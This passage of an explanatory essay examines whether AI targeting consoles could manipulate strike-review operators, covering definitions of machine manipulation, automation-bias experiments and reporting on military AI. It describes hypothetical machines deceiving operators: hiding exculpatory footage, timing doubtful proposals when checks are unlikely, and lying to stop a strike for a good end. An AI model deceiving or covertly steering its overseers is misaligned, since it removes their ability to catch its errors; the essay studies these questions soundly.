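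An outside standard, such as all the evidence the machine holds, avoids these problems. But the effect alone cannot show that manipulation has occurred. If the courtyard camera breaks, the operator also sees only the call and approves, yet nobody has manipulated her. More generally, Jongepier and Klenk object to definitions based on outcomes because many different processes can produce the same outcome.

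Werner doesn't defend a definition based only on effects either. Under a purely objective standard, someone could manipulate a friend by moving her towards a belief they both sincerely consider right. The target's own standards aren't enough, because manipulators can exploit weaknesses she already has, such as a habit of submitting to others.

The broken camera would have failed regardless of how the operator was going to respond, but the machine withholds the footage because it predicts that she will approve without it, or because training favoured displays that got approvals. An investigator can establish this cause without deciding whether the machine has a mind. A definition of manipulation that considers both this kind of cause and the effect on the operator handles the two cases better than one that considers only her mistake.

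### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four dimensions on which definitions of machine manipulation can vary (incentives, intent, covertness and harm), without offering one definition of their own.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward during training. The strike-review machine has one if it earns points for approvals. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the machine may never learn to act on it. An untrained machine could also hide the footage by chance. But designers can change incentives. For example, they could make the machine choose displays using a model in which displays have no effect on the operator's decision. Every display would then have the same predicted chance of approval, so the machine would have no incentive to hide the footage.

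Carroll and colleagues define a system as having intent when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They worry that a definition of manipulation that leaves out intent would be too broad. A machine that is still learning might try displays at random and happen to hide the footage one night. Its behaviour could be covert, harmful and something it had an incentive to do, but would seem accidental. Once the machine has learned that hiding the footage works and hides it regularly, the behaviour is no longer an accident.

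Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The strike-review operator knows that software selects her evidence, but she doesn't know that it picks evidence that makes her more likely to approve. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that an influence the person knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. This division doesn't fit the machine that repeats alerts until the operator approves. She knows what it is doing and doesn't agree to it, but she can still refuse to approve, so "coercion" seems too strong.

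Harm is hard to assess because it requires a comparison. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by Richens and colleagues under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it. The machine has left the operator worse informed if her old console showed every report, but not if it showed only intercepted calls, even though the machine could easily have shown her the footage. The definition must also specify whose harm counts. A mistaken strike does the most harm to the man in the car, whom the machine never tried to influence.

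In the main example, the machine has an incentive to hide the footage, does so systematically, and conceals this from the operator. It also causes harm if she would otherwise have seen both reports and refused. It would therefore count as manipulative even under a strict definition that required all four conditions, if functional intention is enough.

### A looser sense, and replies since 2025

Some philosophers accept that manipulation in the strict sense requires a conscious or human-like intention, but describe what machines do in other terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson (2022) the idea that technologies can manipulate in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm (2022) called such influences "manipulation-like". These proposals don't dispute the no-intention argument's conclusion about manipulation in the strict sense, but they make it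 less important, because most reasons to object to hiding the footage apply whichever term people use.

Work from 2025 and 2026 hasn't settled the question. In Renzo's 2025 account, a manipulator uses another person's reasoning for the manipulator's own ends. This would cover a machine only if the machine's objective counted as an end, or if the machine served the ends of someone behind it.

Cohen's 2025 account makes it easier for a machine to count as a manipulator, because he treats the intention to operate someone like a mechanism as a typical feature of manipulation, not a necessary one. A machine without that intention could still be a manipulator, though a less typical one. In his 2026 revision of the encyclopedia entry, Noggle considers two simpler answers, that manipulation requires no state of mind and that such machines cannot manipulate. He expects many people to find both unappealing.

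### Blame and loss

The answer matters most for blame. Jongepier and Klenk note that manipulation always seems to be a reason for blame or praise, which people usually reserve for those who can form intentions. If the machine cannot deserve blame, someone else still may, such as a developer who chose to reward approvals or a commander who ignored warnings about the result. Carroll and colleagues say attributing intent to a system doesn't relieve its designers of responsibility.

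However, a rule against manipulation may not need to depend on intent. Carroll and colleagues point out that the law on market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

The operator suffers the same loss whether or not anyone intended it. She approves a strike that her own standard rules out, whether a commander ordered the machine to hide the footage, the machine calculated that hiding it would work, or training produced the habit without anyone noticing. A broken camera could cause the same mistake once, but this machine predicts her response and will hide footage whenever seeing it would lead her to refuse.

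## How does manipulation differ from trusting the machine too much?

An operator who trusts the machine too much can approve a strike she should have refused, even if no one manipulates her. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of mistake. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, calls them commission errors and omission errors. She makes a commission error when she follows the machine's advice despite conflicting information, such as what she can see for herself. She makes an omission error when she fails to act because the machine didn't alert her.

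Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give two reasons why people rely on machines too much. It saves mental effort, and people feel less guilty about a bad outcome if they can share responsibility with a system and the people who chose that system. They call the second reason moral buffering. People can rely too much on a machine for either reason even when the machine has no objective involving the operator's decision.

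When a machine manipulates an operator, it uses a prediction of her response to decide what to tell her. Suppose a console speaks in a warm, human voice. If its designers chose the voice because operators approve more strikes when they hear it, they are steering the operators. If they chose it because it is easy to understand in a noisy room, any extra trust is a side effect.

### The same approval from two causes

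Suppose the strike-review operator works at an older console, which lists every report in the order it arrives and adds a recommendation. The intercepted call arrived first and the console recommends a strike, so she approves without scrolling down to the courtyard footage. At the adaptive console, the machine shows her the call and withholds the footage because it predicts she will then approve. A log of her decisions would look the same in both cases.

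Her mistakes at the two consoles are different. At the older console, she could have found the footage but gave the recommendation too much weight. At the adaptive console, she may have carefully examined everything on the screen, but she still trusted the machine to show her what mattered. Manipulation can therefore also depend on misplaced trust, but in this case the machine was using that trust to get an approval.

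The remedies are different too. To use invented figures, suppose the footage should change her mind about 100 proposals. At the older console, she opens the footage for 40 and wrongly approves the other 60. After training, and with more time for each proposal, she opens it for 90 and wrongly approves only 10. If the adaptive machine hides the footage every time, she wrongly approves all 100, before and after the training. The training could even make her more confident, because she would have checked and found nothing wrong.

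Training could still help if it taught her to suspect that something was missing, or if she could look at the camera's recordings without going through the machine. But reading the screen more carefully is not enough.

Asking the operator to think before she sees the recommendation has the same limitation. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) suggests this as a remedy for over-trust, along with showing advice only when the person asks for it. It cites an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced over-trust. A pause at the older console would give the operator time to form her own view of all the reports, but at the adaptive console she would form her own view only of the call.

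An engineer could look for the difference by running the same proposal twice, each time with a model of a different operator loaded. The older console would show the same screen both times. If the adaptive console's screen changed, the engineer would know that it was tailoring the display, but not whether it did so to inform the operators or to get their approval. An unchanged screen wouldn't rule out manipulation, since the designers could have tuned the console to operators in general.

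### How readily people defer about targets

Holbrook and colleagues tested over-trust in a simulated drone mission, first with 135 university students and then online with 423 adults in the United States. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers began by showing them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its assessment, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

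The robot couldn't actually process images. It agreed with participants in half the rounds and disagreed in the other half, whether or not they were right.

| | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Went against their first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
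| Identified the target correctly at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identified the target correctly after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

After a disagreement, the online adults did worse than if they had guessed.

This is close to a pure case of over-trust, because the robot had no preferred answer and no model of the participant. The researchers did mislead people about what the robot could do, and its more talkative versions put some pressure on them, for example by thanking them for changing their minds. But the pressure probably explains little of the result, because people changed their identification in 65.1 per cent of disagreements with a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent with the humanlike robot.

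Changing an answer could be reasonable. Suppose a participant is 60 per cent sure that she saw the enemy symbol, and believes that the robot is right 75 per cent of the time. If the robot disagrees, the probability that she is right falls from 60 to 33 per cent, so she should change her answer. The online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves (3.78 against 2.85 on a five-point scale). Their mistake was to believe this of a machine that had told them it was fallible. They couldn't correct that belief during the task, because nobody told them which answers were right.

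Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task did not resemble real military procedures and recommend testing people with relevant expertise. Their experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so they don't show that people defer to machines more than to colleagues.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) compared suggestions from a human analyst with suggestions from an AI algorithm. The survey experiment included about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After some practice, each person had to say whether ten aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each, and the pictures hid some or all of the identifying features. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from the analyst or the algorithm,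 which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

People changed their answer after 23 per cent of the suggestions. This isn't directly comparable with the much higher rates in the drone experiments, because it includes suggestions that agreed with the person's first answer. About half would have agreed, so the rate after a disagreement could have been as high as 46 per cent. People don't always prefer a machine's advice. When the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and trained, people changed their answers most often for the human. When they described it as still in training, people did so more often for the AI.

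Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on how much people knew about AI. The predicted chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who change their answers less often don't necessarily judge better, but there was some evidence that knowing more about AI went with better judgment. Among people who had done badly during practice, those with more background in AI used its advice more accurately, with accuracy rising from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. These results give some support to training as a remedy for over-trust, but the researchers didn't assign people to learn about AI, so other differences between people may explain them.

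Officer cadets in Australia were much less willing to rely on a machine. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 54 of them in August 2024 and another 27 the next month. Each cadet acted as a gunner protecting colleagues and watched twelve clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger produced either a weapon, such as a rifle, or a harmless object, such as a camera, and the cadet had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software would add, and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers darkened and blurred the clips for the second group.

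The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets chose correctly. They did so 77.6 per cent of the time with clear clips and 69.4 per cent with blurred ones. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that some of the ethical worry about such software is premature, though they call for more research. With so few cadets, especially in the second group, the experiments cannot rule out a moderate effect. Cadets with blurred clips more often said that a wrong label had affected their decision negatively (45.2 per cent of responses, compared with 34.2 per cent for clear clips).

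Differences between the tasks could explain why the cadets relied on the machine so much less than the people in the drone experiments. The cadets could watch the stranger for themselves, and many said they stopped trusting the labels after they noticed a mistake. The drone participants had only a brief memory to rely on and never found out when the robot was wrong. The strike-review operator is more like the drone participants, because she sees the man in the car only through the machine and may never learn who he was.

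People may also trust a machine about facts while doubting its moral judgment. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether the robot understood morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. But people can report only the influences they notice, so the robot may still have influenced them. One participant didn't particularly trust its advice but still called it "useful for intel". An operator with that attitude might reject a machine's moral arguments but accept its choice of evidence.

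### Reports from recent wars

Over-trust has probably contributed to deaths in war. In 2003, two accidents involving the US Patriot missile system killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures in which an automated aid made an error and the crews' organisation habitually defaulted to the automatic settings. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, blames the short time crews had to veto an attack. Neither account suggests that the system selected information to influence the crews.

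The most detailed recent reports are about the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, which the US military used in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's report that US forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly because of AI. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many people can work at once and some may have reviewed targets before the war began.

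Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration by a Pentagon official in which Maven weighed the available forces and presented a commander with options. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how the software had performed in Iran. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports that Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, told Bloomberg that AI helps soldiers make "smarter decisions faster". The article adds that humans still pulled the trigger. These statements don't show how often people rejected the software's proposals. Even a very low rejection rate wouldn't prove over-trust, since most of them might have been sound.

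Former officials say in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the AI systems largely worked as programmed, but that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein, says that militaries use such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Generating so many targets could leave reviewers less time for each one and so encourage over-trust, but it is not the same as rewarding the software for the reviewers' approvals.

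In the worst reported incident of the war, a missile strike on a school in Minab killed more than 165 people, most of them schoolgirls. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, people familiar with the preliminary findings blamed outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, so a fresh check could have caught the error. This evidence does not establish whether the software recommended the target or whether a reviewer deferred to it.

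Evidence from other conflicts has similar gaps. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but a total for civilian harm doesn't show how much of it over-trust caused. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* gives a false-positive rate of 10 per cent for Lavender, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza, without naming a source. Even if the figure is accurate, it measures the software's mistakes, not how closely people checked its output.

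This coverage describes software that finds and ranks targets and presents options. It contains no evidence of a machine that adapts to the individual who approves a strike. But reporters would struggle to discover such a feature in classified software, so its absence from the coverage is only weak evidence that no military uses one. Newsmax says that users can talk to Maven in ordinary language, which could reveal a good deal about what each of them is looking for. Such software could therefore collect the material for an operator model, but the report doesn't show that Maven builds one.

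### How over-trust would help a manipulative machine

Good evidence, mostly from simulations, shows that people can trust machines too much when identifying targets. The claim that a machine could manipulate a strike operator is inferred from this evidence and from experiments in which machines steered people in games, trivia and conversations, on the assumption that something similar could happen at a military console. Over-trust makes the inference more plausible, because an operator who already defers to a machine is easier to steer.

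Sharkey, who wrote his guidelines as chair of a group that campaigns for control of robotic weapons, lists four tendencies of fast, automatic thinking. People rely on this kind of thinking more under stress or time pressure, because both disrupt careful thought. Sharkey was concerned with ordinary supervision, so the last column below is an inference about what a machine that steers its operator could do.

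| Tendency | An ordinary mistake | How a machine could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring ambiguity and doubt | The operator feels certain that a doubtful target is legitimate. | Send doubtful proposals when she has little time. |
| Inventing causes and intentions | She sees people loading muck rakes onto a truck and takes the rakes for rifles. | Play the intercepted call first, so that she interprets later clips in the light of it. |
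| Believing suggestions and looking for confirmation | She accepts a target because the computer suggested it. | Recommend a strike before showing her any evidence. |
| Overlooking missing evidence | She sees a man firing a rifle but not the wolf he is shooting at. | Leave out the courtyard footage. |

Sharkey considers it unacceptable for a program to select a target that a human then merely approves, as happens in the strike-review case. He cites Mary Cummings's study of an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which operators working this way became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. That effect didn't depend on the computer having any information about the operators. A machine with an operator model could also learn when they were least likely to notice a bad recommendation.

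Suppose, with invented figures, that an operator thoroughly checks half of all proposals. If doubtful proposals arrive at random, she checks half of those too. But if the machine can predict with 80 per cent accuracy whether she will check the next proposal, and sends doubtful ones only when it predicts that she won't, she will check only one in five of them. More training might lead her to check more often, but the machine would still send doubtful proposals when she was least likely to check.

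The drone experiments suggest another way for a machine to choose when to manipulate an operator. Students who changed their identification after the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, while those who kept it had started at 66. The robot did not take their confidence into account when it disagreed. A machine that could estimate an operator's confidence, perhaps from how long she hesitated, could disagree only when she was unsure. It could also agree with her to make her more confident in a decision that served its objective. Participants who heard the robot agree became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

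Over-trust could also hide the manipulation. If the operator rarely scrolls down, the machine can put the footage at the bottom of the list instead of withholding it. An investigator would later find it there and might conclude that the operator had been careless.

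## Is it wrong to manipulate an operator into a better decision?

In the examples so far, manipulation mostly led the operator to approve strikes she should have refused. It is harder to say why it would be wrong for a machine to use the same methods to stop her from approving an unlawful strike.

Suppose an invented law forbids a strike unless the target is more than 80 per cent likely to be a combatant. The strike-review operator usually applies the same standard, but two of her friends died in an attack this morning, and the machine predicts that tonight she will approve any strike above 50 per cent. If it shows her both the intercepted call and the courtyard footage, she will put the likelihood at 60 per cent and approve an unlawful strike. If it hides the call, she will put it at 20 per cent and refuse.

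This machine aims for a refusal only because the evidence is too weak. If the evidence put the man at 90 per cent, the machine would show the operator all of it. Its goal therefore depends on the evidence, unlike that of a machine scored on approvals. But the display still misleads her, because she believes the figure is 20 per cent when the machine's own estimate is 60.

### The Thompson drone

*Military AI* (Probasco and Jang, 2025) discusses a machine that might interrupt a massacre. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers attacked the Vietnamese village of My Lai, expecting to find the enemy. They found civilians, mostly old men, women and children, and killed between 175 and 500 people. Hugh Thompson, an Army helicopter pilot, landed several times to help the villagers. He argued with Lieutenant William Calley, who told him to mind his own business. Thompson then went to get people out of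 a bunker himself, and told his crew to shoot the soldiers if they fired on him or the villagers.

Probasco and Jang imagine a "Thompson drone" that could take Thompson's place in a future war. It would recognise civilians and speak or send text messages to the troops below. In 2025 they thought it was not yet possible but increasingly plausible. The drone could show the soldiers images of the civilians or keep sending alerts. It could also assess the soldiers' mental state and tailor its messages to it.

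Probasco and Jang would call this drone a coach, because it can question the soldiers' goals but the soldiers can ignore it. A tool has a narrower purpose, such as recognising targets. An enforcer leaves people no real choice, as the drone would if it threatened to shoot. If the drone reported disobedience to headquarters, it would still be a coach, but a harder one to ignore.

This classification works for open interference but not for hidden steering. By its measure, the strike-review operator has plenty of freedom, because her approve button still works and she can overrule the machine that hides the call. But she doesn't know there is anything to overrule. Probasco and Jang acknowledge that it is hard to tell coaching from manipulation.

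Tuning a message to its listeners could be manipulative or not. The drone might use short sentences and a calm voice to help frightened soldiers understand the warning, because they take in little else. Or it might imitate the voice of a friend who died that morning, because its model predicts that they will obey him. The soldiers would hear every word either way, but the imitation would mislead them about who was speaking.

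### Open and hidden ways to stop the same strike

An open machine could show the operator both reports and warn her that the evidence reaches only 60 per cent when the law requires 80. It could also put the footage of the children at the top of the screen. This might upset her, but an appeal to emotion isn't manipulative just because it works. The children are there, and distress is a fitting response to the thought of killing their father. If the machine showed footage of children from another village, it would be using the same emotion to mislead her.

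The designers have to choose some display, so defenders of nudges (subtle influences meant to improve people's choices without forcing them) might say the designers may as well choose one that prevents unlawful strikes. But as with the man on the crowded subway train, being unable to avoid some influence doesn't justify exploiting it.

The designers can still choose well among the available displays. They could put the footage first, as the senior analyst did to correct for the weight the operator gives to calls. The machine could also show her that the man is 60 per cent likely to be a combatant and 40 per cent likely to be a civilian, instead of giving only the figure that favours refusal. Hiding the call is different, because no display has to leave it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that a nudge can be manipulative and still be justified.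 Whether that is true here depends partly on what makes manipulation wrong.

### Harm, autonomy and using people

The simplest explanation of why manipulation is wrong, that it harms the person manipulated, explains little here because the trick keeps the operator from committing an unlawful killing and perhaps prevents prosecution and years of guilt. The encyclopedia notes that few philosophers, if any, think this harm is the only thing wrong with manipulation, because manipulating someone for their own good can still seem wrong.

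Manipulation can also do harm by replacing a well-informed choice with a badly informed one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that manipulation is objectionable partly because the people whose lives are at stake usually know things that outsiders don't. That reason is weaker for the operator, because the life at stake belongs to the man in the car and the machine has more evidence than she does. But she may still know something missing from the machine's evidence, such as a remark from a liaison officer about who uses the house.

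A second explanation is that manipulation undermines autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own choices. The encyclopedia tests this with a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. He seems to be supporting her own decision, yet helping her honestly would have been better. One way to explain both reactions is that he weakens her autonomy briefly but strengthens it overall.

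The angry operator is in a similar position if she accepted the 80 per cent rule when she was calm, because the machine is then holding her to her own standard. The philosopher Sarah Buss would add that the machine hasn't taken her choice away, since manipulation usually relies on the target choosing for herself. But false information makes a person less able to achieve her own aims. The operator might want to know tonight that she was about to break her own rule, and the machine prevents the strike without letting her find out.

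If the operator never accepted the rule, the machine does frustrate her aims. But nobody owes her the freedom to kill someone unlawfully, so this isn't a strong objection. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. On Gibert's view, a critic would have to say which right the machine infringes, and the best candidate is the operator's right to see the evidence she has to judge. *Manipulation in Work and Play*, a reply to Gibert, argues that the more serious question is whether manipulation is wrong by default. It also objects that Gibert's counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games, where people dispute whether manipulative tactics are acceptable.

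The third explanation is that a manipulator treats a person as something to operate. In Renzo's 2025 account, the manipulator uses the person's reasoning for his own ends, even if his end is for her to get what she wants. The hidden call fits this account closely. The operator reasons correctly from the footage and refuses, without knowing that the machine selected the footage so that her reasoning would lead her to refuse.

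Kantian explanations like this one are too broad if they imply that every appeal to emotion is disrespectful. Renzo's version doesn't have to imply this, since an honest picture of the children gives the operator a reason to refuse and leaves her to respond to it. His version also doesn't settle how serious the wrong is, and being used for a few minutes is much less serious than being killed by a missile.

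Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a relationship also fits this case well. A machine that withholds evidence to control the operator's verdict breaks the terms that make her review useful, whereas a poker player who bluffs doesn't break any terms, because the other players expect bluffing.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen disputes the assumption behind all these explanations, that manipulation is inherently wrong. He argues that no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or exploitation, is present in every case. He may be right about a host who uses a little flattery to put a shy guest at ease. But the machine that hides the call deceives the operator, so it needs a justification even if manipulation in general does not.

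### Do the lives saved outweigh the wrong?

The obvious justification is that an innocent person may be about to die. The encyclopedia gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb. Few people would tell him to stop, and few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. If it is acceptable to trick the terrorist to save lives, it seems at least as acceptable to trick a grieving operator, who loses nothing she had a right to keep.

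This argument succeeds in some cases. But the wrong can be outweighed without disappearing, and the interrogator should still use an honest method if he has one that works. The console's designers usually have one. The machine could warn the operator, call a second reviewer or hold her approval until a lawyer has seen it. Locking the strike interferes with her more than hiding the call does, because she can no longer approve it. But she knows that the machine has stopped her, and she can object.

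The lock also makes hidden steering harder to defend. A machine reliable enough to deceive the operator about a strike should be reliable enough to block the strike openly. If commanders don't trust it to block strikes, they have even less reason to let it decide them in secret.

A drone over a village can't lock the soldiers' rifles, and Probasco and Jang point out that a commander might ignore the drone or shoot it down. Suppose the soldiers have begun killing villagers and ignored every warning, and the drone could stop them by falsely announcing that headquarters has ordered a ceasefire. The lie seems justified because open means have failed, the victims will die within minutes, and the soldiers have no right to continue. But this argument for lying in an emergency doesn't support a console that routinely hides evidence from its operators.

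Routine use makes the machine's own mistakes more important. Suppose, with invented figures, that it identifies 100 strikes in a year that it considers unlawful and that operators are inclined to approve. It is right about 90 of them and wrong about 10. The operators respond to open warnings as follows, whereas hiding evidence gets them to refuse every time:

| | Open warnings | Hidden evidence |
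|---|---|---|
| Unlawful strikes prevented (of 90) | 75 | 90 |
| Lawful strikes prevented by mistake (of 10) | 4 | 10 |
| Times an operator overrules the machine | 21 | 0 |

Hiding evidence prevents 15 more unlawful strikes, but also 6 more lawful ones. Many people would accept that exchange, because a commander can often reconsider a decision not to strike but can never undo a strike. The exchange looks worse if the 6 lawful strikes would have stopped attacks on friendly troops or on other civilians.

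The last row matters more over time. Suppose a software fault raises the machine's mistaken judgments from 10 to 40, and operators still overrule 60 per cent of them. With open warnings, they now overrule the machine 39 times instead of 21, and somebody can investigate why. With hidden evidence, they still never overrule it. Refusals rise by 30, but this might only mean that the proposals have got worse. The operators were supposed to catch the machine's mistakes, but they can't do so when it manipulates them into agreeing with it.

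An operator who is steered may also get less practice at making judgments. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's staff college, make a related argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They draw on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and decide what to do about it. People acquire this ability by deliberating and acting. They fear that commanders who repeatedly defer to AI will lose it, even if the AI improves their decisions. They also point out that commanders will sometimes have to decide without AI.

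They argue from philosophy and military experience, and don't measure any loss of skill. They are also concerned with deference, whereas the steered operator does deliberate. But she deliberates about a case the machine has made easy for her. She needs to practise holding back when she is angry and the evidence is tempting, but never gets to. If the machine fails one night and both reports appear, she will be no better prepared than on her first day. An open lock has some of the same disadvantage, though an operator who runs into it at least learns she was about to make a mistake.

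### When people accept a white lie

Public opinion might seem to favour some deception by a machine that is trying to help. In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) asked 147 people from Mechanical Turk to imagine a search for earthquake victims in a damaged building. In one group, 49 people considered how to treat a human teammate. Another 50 judged a robot's behaviour towards its human teammate, and the remaining 48 considered how to treat a robot teammate. They rated several kinds of behaviour on a five-point scale, including three that misled or manoeuvred the teammate:

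- Falsely reporting that an area was already clear, so that the teammate would search somewhere else.
- Explaining a roundabout route by saying that a door was blocked, because the true explanation involved rubble in several places.
- Silently blocking the teammate's path, so that the teammate had to take a longer route and unlock a door on the way.

People were sharply divided about the false report, and their answers didn't differ significantly between the groups. They were more willing to accept the white lie about the door, especially when a human told it to a robot, in which case about 60 per cent approved. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, approval remained positive only in the group with a robot teammate. People were ambivalent about a human blocking another human's path. They were more accepting of a robot blocking a human's path, and about 60 per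 cent approved of blocking a robot's path.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that the public seems positive about lying for the greater good, at least in the abstract. But participants approved most of people misleading robots, which has little bearing on machines misleading operators. Across all the questions, they viewed a robot misleading a human almost the same way as one human misleading another. They didn't seem to think that a machine's good intentions or lack of guilt gave it special permission to mislead people.

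The wording may also have increased approval. Participants read that it was fine to give the false information "since it achieves greater teaming performance", so they didn't have to consider whether the lie would work. None of them were soldiers, and they were judging lies told to someone else. Their approval would not settle the moral question anyway, but it dropped when the teammate would find out about the lie. People who accept a lie only while it stays secret may doubt that they could justify it to the person deceived.

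Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare such machines with doctors, who once had wide freedom to deceive patients. An old Hippocratic text advised them to conceal most things during treatment. Both doctors and patients now support this less. Deception also weakens the trust it relies on, since placebos work less well once patients know that doctors prescribe them. Similarly, operators who learn that a console hides calls for good reasons may start to doubt its honest warnings too.

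### Orders, enlistment and consent

Soldiers give up more of their autonomy than patients do. They accept orders, often without learning the reasons for them. If a commander may send a soldier to her death, it is not obvious why it would be wrong for a machine to steer her away from a crime.

*Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (Sparrow and Henschke, 2023) discusses machines that direct soldiers. The title replies to Paul Scharre, who used the centaur, with its human head and horse's body, as an image for teams in which people direct machines. *Conscientious Centaurs* quotes his view that the best systems "will combine human and machine intelligence". He expects machines to contribute speed and precision, and people to contribute flexibility and moral judgment. According to an article in War on the Rocks, people will similarly remain in command of missions without performing every task by hand.

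Sparrow and Henschke think many teams will look more like the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body. AI is already better at choosing targets and setting priorities than robots are at crossing mud or loading ammunition, so it makes sense for machines to do the thinking while people do the physical work. Amazon's warehouses already work this way, with software telling workers what to collect and where to find it. Once a machine is usually right, a soldier who ignores its advice may endanger her comrades, and the advice gradually becomes as hard to refuse as an order.

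The two sides disagree even about existing weapons. Scharre's example of a centaur is an automated gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. It can fire without human help, but US doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this person almost never contradicts the machine, which would make the team a minotaur. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how often operators refuse to authorise an engagement and how often they are right to refuse. If the machine steers the operator, any team would look like a centaur from outside, because she still examines the evidence and appears to decide for herself.

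Sparrow and Henschke consider two objections to command by machines. A Kantian could say that a machine can't respect people and so treats them merely as means. A philosophical republican, who thinks freedom requires protection from arbitrary power, could say that a machine's power is always arbitrary because it can't take part in giving and answering reasons. They think both objections have merit but face the same reply, that soldiers consent to serve larger purposes when they enlist and that human officers also have fairly arbitrary power over them. Even so, Sparrow and Henschke find it hard to avoid the sense that something is wrong with letting machines send people to their deaths.

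Their reply works better for orders than for hidden steering. A soldier knows when she has received an order, so she can ask about it, complain about it afterwards, or refuse it if it is clearly unlawful. Thompson could challenge Calley because he could see what Calley was doing. A soldier can't challenge steering that is hidden from her, so consenting to obey orders doesn't mean consenting to be steered in secret.

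The operator's job is to decide whether the evidence justifies a strike, so withholding part of it conflicts with the role the operator accepted. A defender could answer that soldiers also accept secrecy. A driver isn't wronged, for example, if she doesn't know what is in her truck or why it has to arrive by dawn. But her job doesn't require her to judge the contents.

More specific consent would be a better justification. Probasco and Jang ask whether agreeing to deploy with an AI overseer counts as an exercise of agency. That probably depends on what the soldier agreed to and whether she could have refused without damaging her career. An operator could agree, while rested and calm, to let the machine lock any strike it classifies as unlawful, much as someone might give a friend the car keys before a party. The operator would then know about the lock in advance and recognise it when it happened.

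She could also agree to let the machine deceive her in the same circumstances. This would remove part of the wrong, because she would have chosen the policy herself. But Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask what a patient is consenting to if the doctor won't reveal the whole truth, and a similar question applies to the operator. She can't approve each deception as it happens, because asking her would reveal it. If she agrees only in general terms, she may not foresee how often the machine will deceive her or how often it will be wrong.

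If the agreement is detailed enough to be informed, it may also stop the deception from working, though a lock would still work. Suppose the operator knows that the machine hides intercepted calls when it expects her to approve an unlawful strike. On the night after her friends' deaths, she sees footage of a man with children, but no intercepted call. She may guess that the machine has hidden one, correct for it and return to 60 per cent, which is enough for her to approve the strike.

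## Does a manipulated operator still control a lethal decision?

The strike-review operator can always press the reject button, even when the machine has arranged the evidence so that she won't. Whether this gives her control depends on what control requires, which people have debated mainly for weapons that select their own targets. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, has called since 2013 for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and the phrase has spread to treaty talks and national policies.

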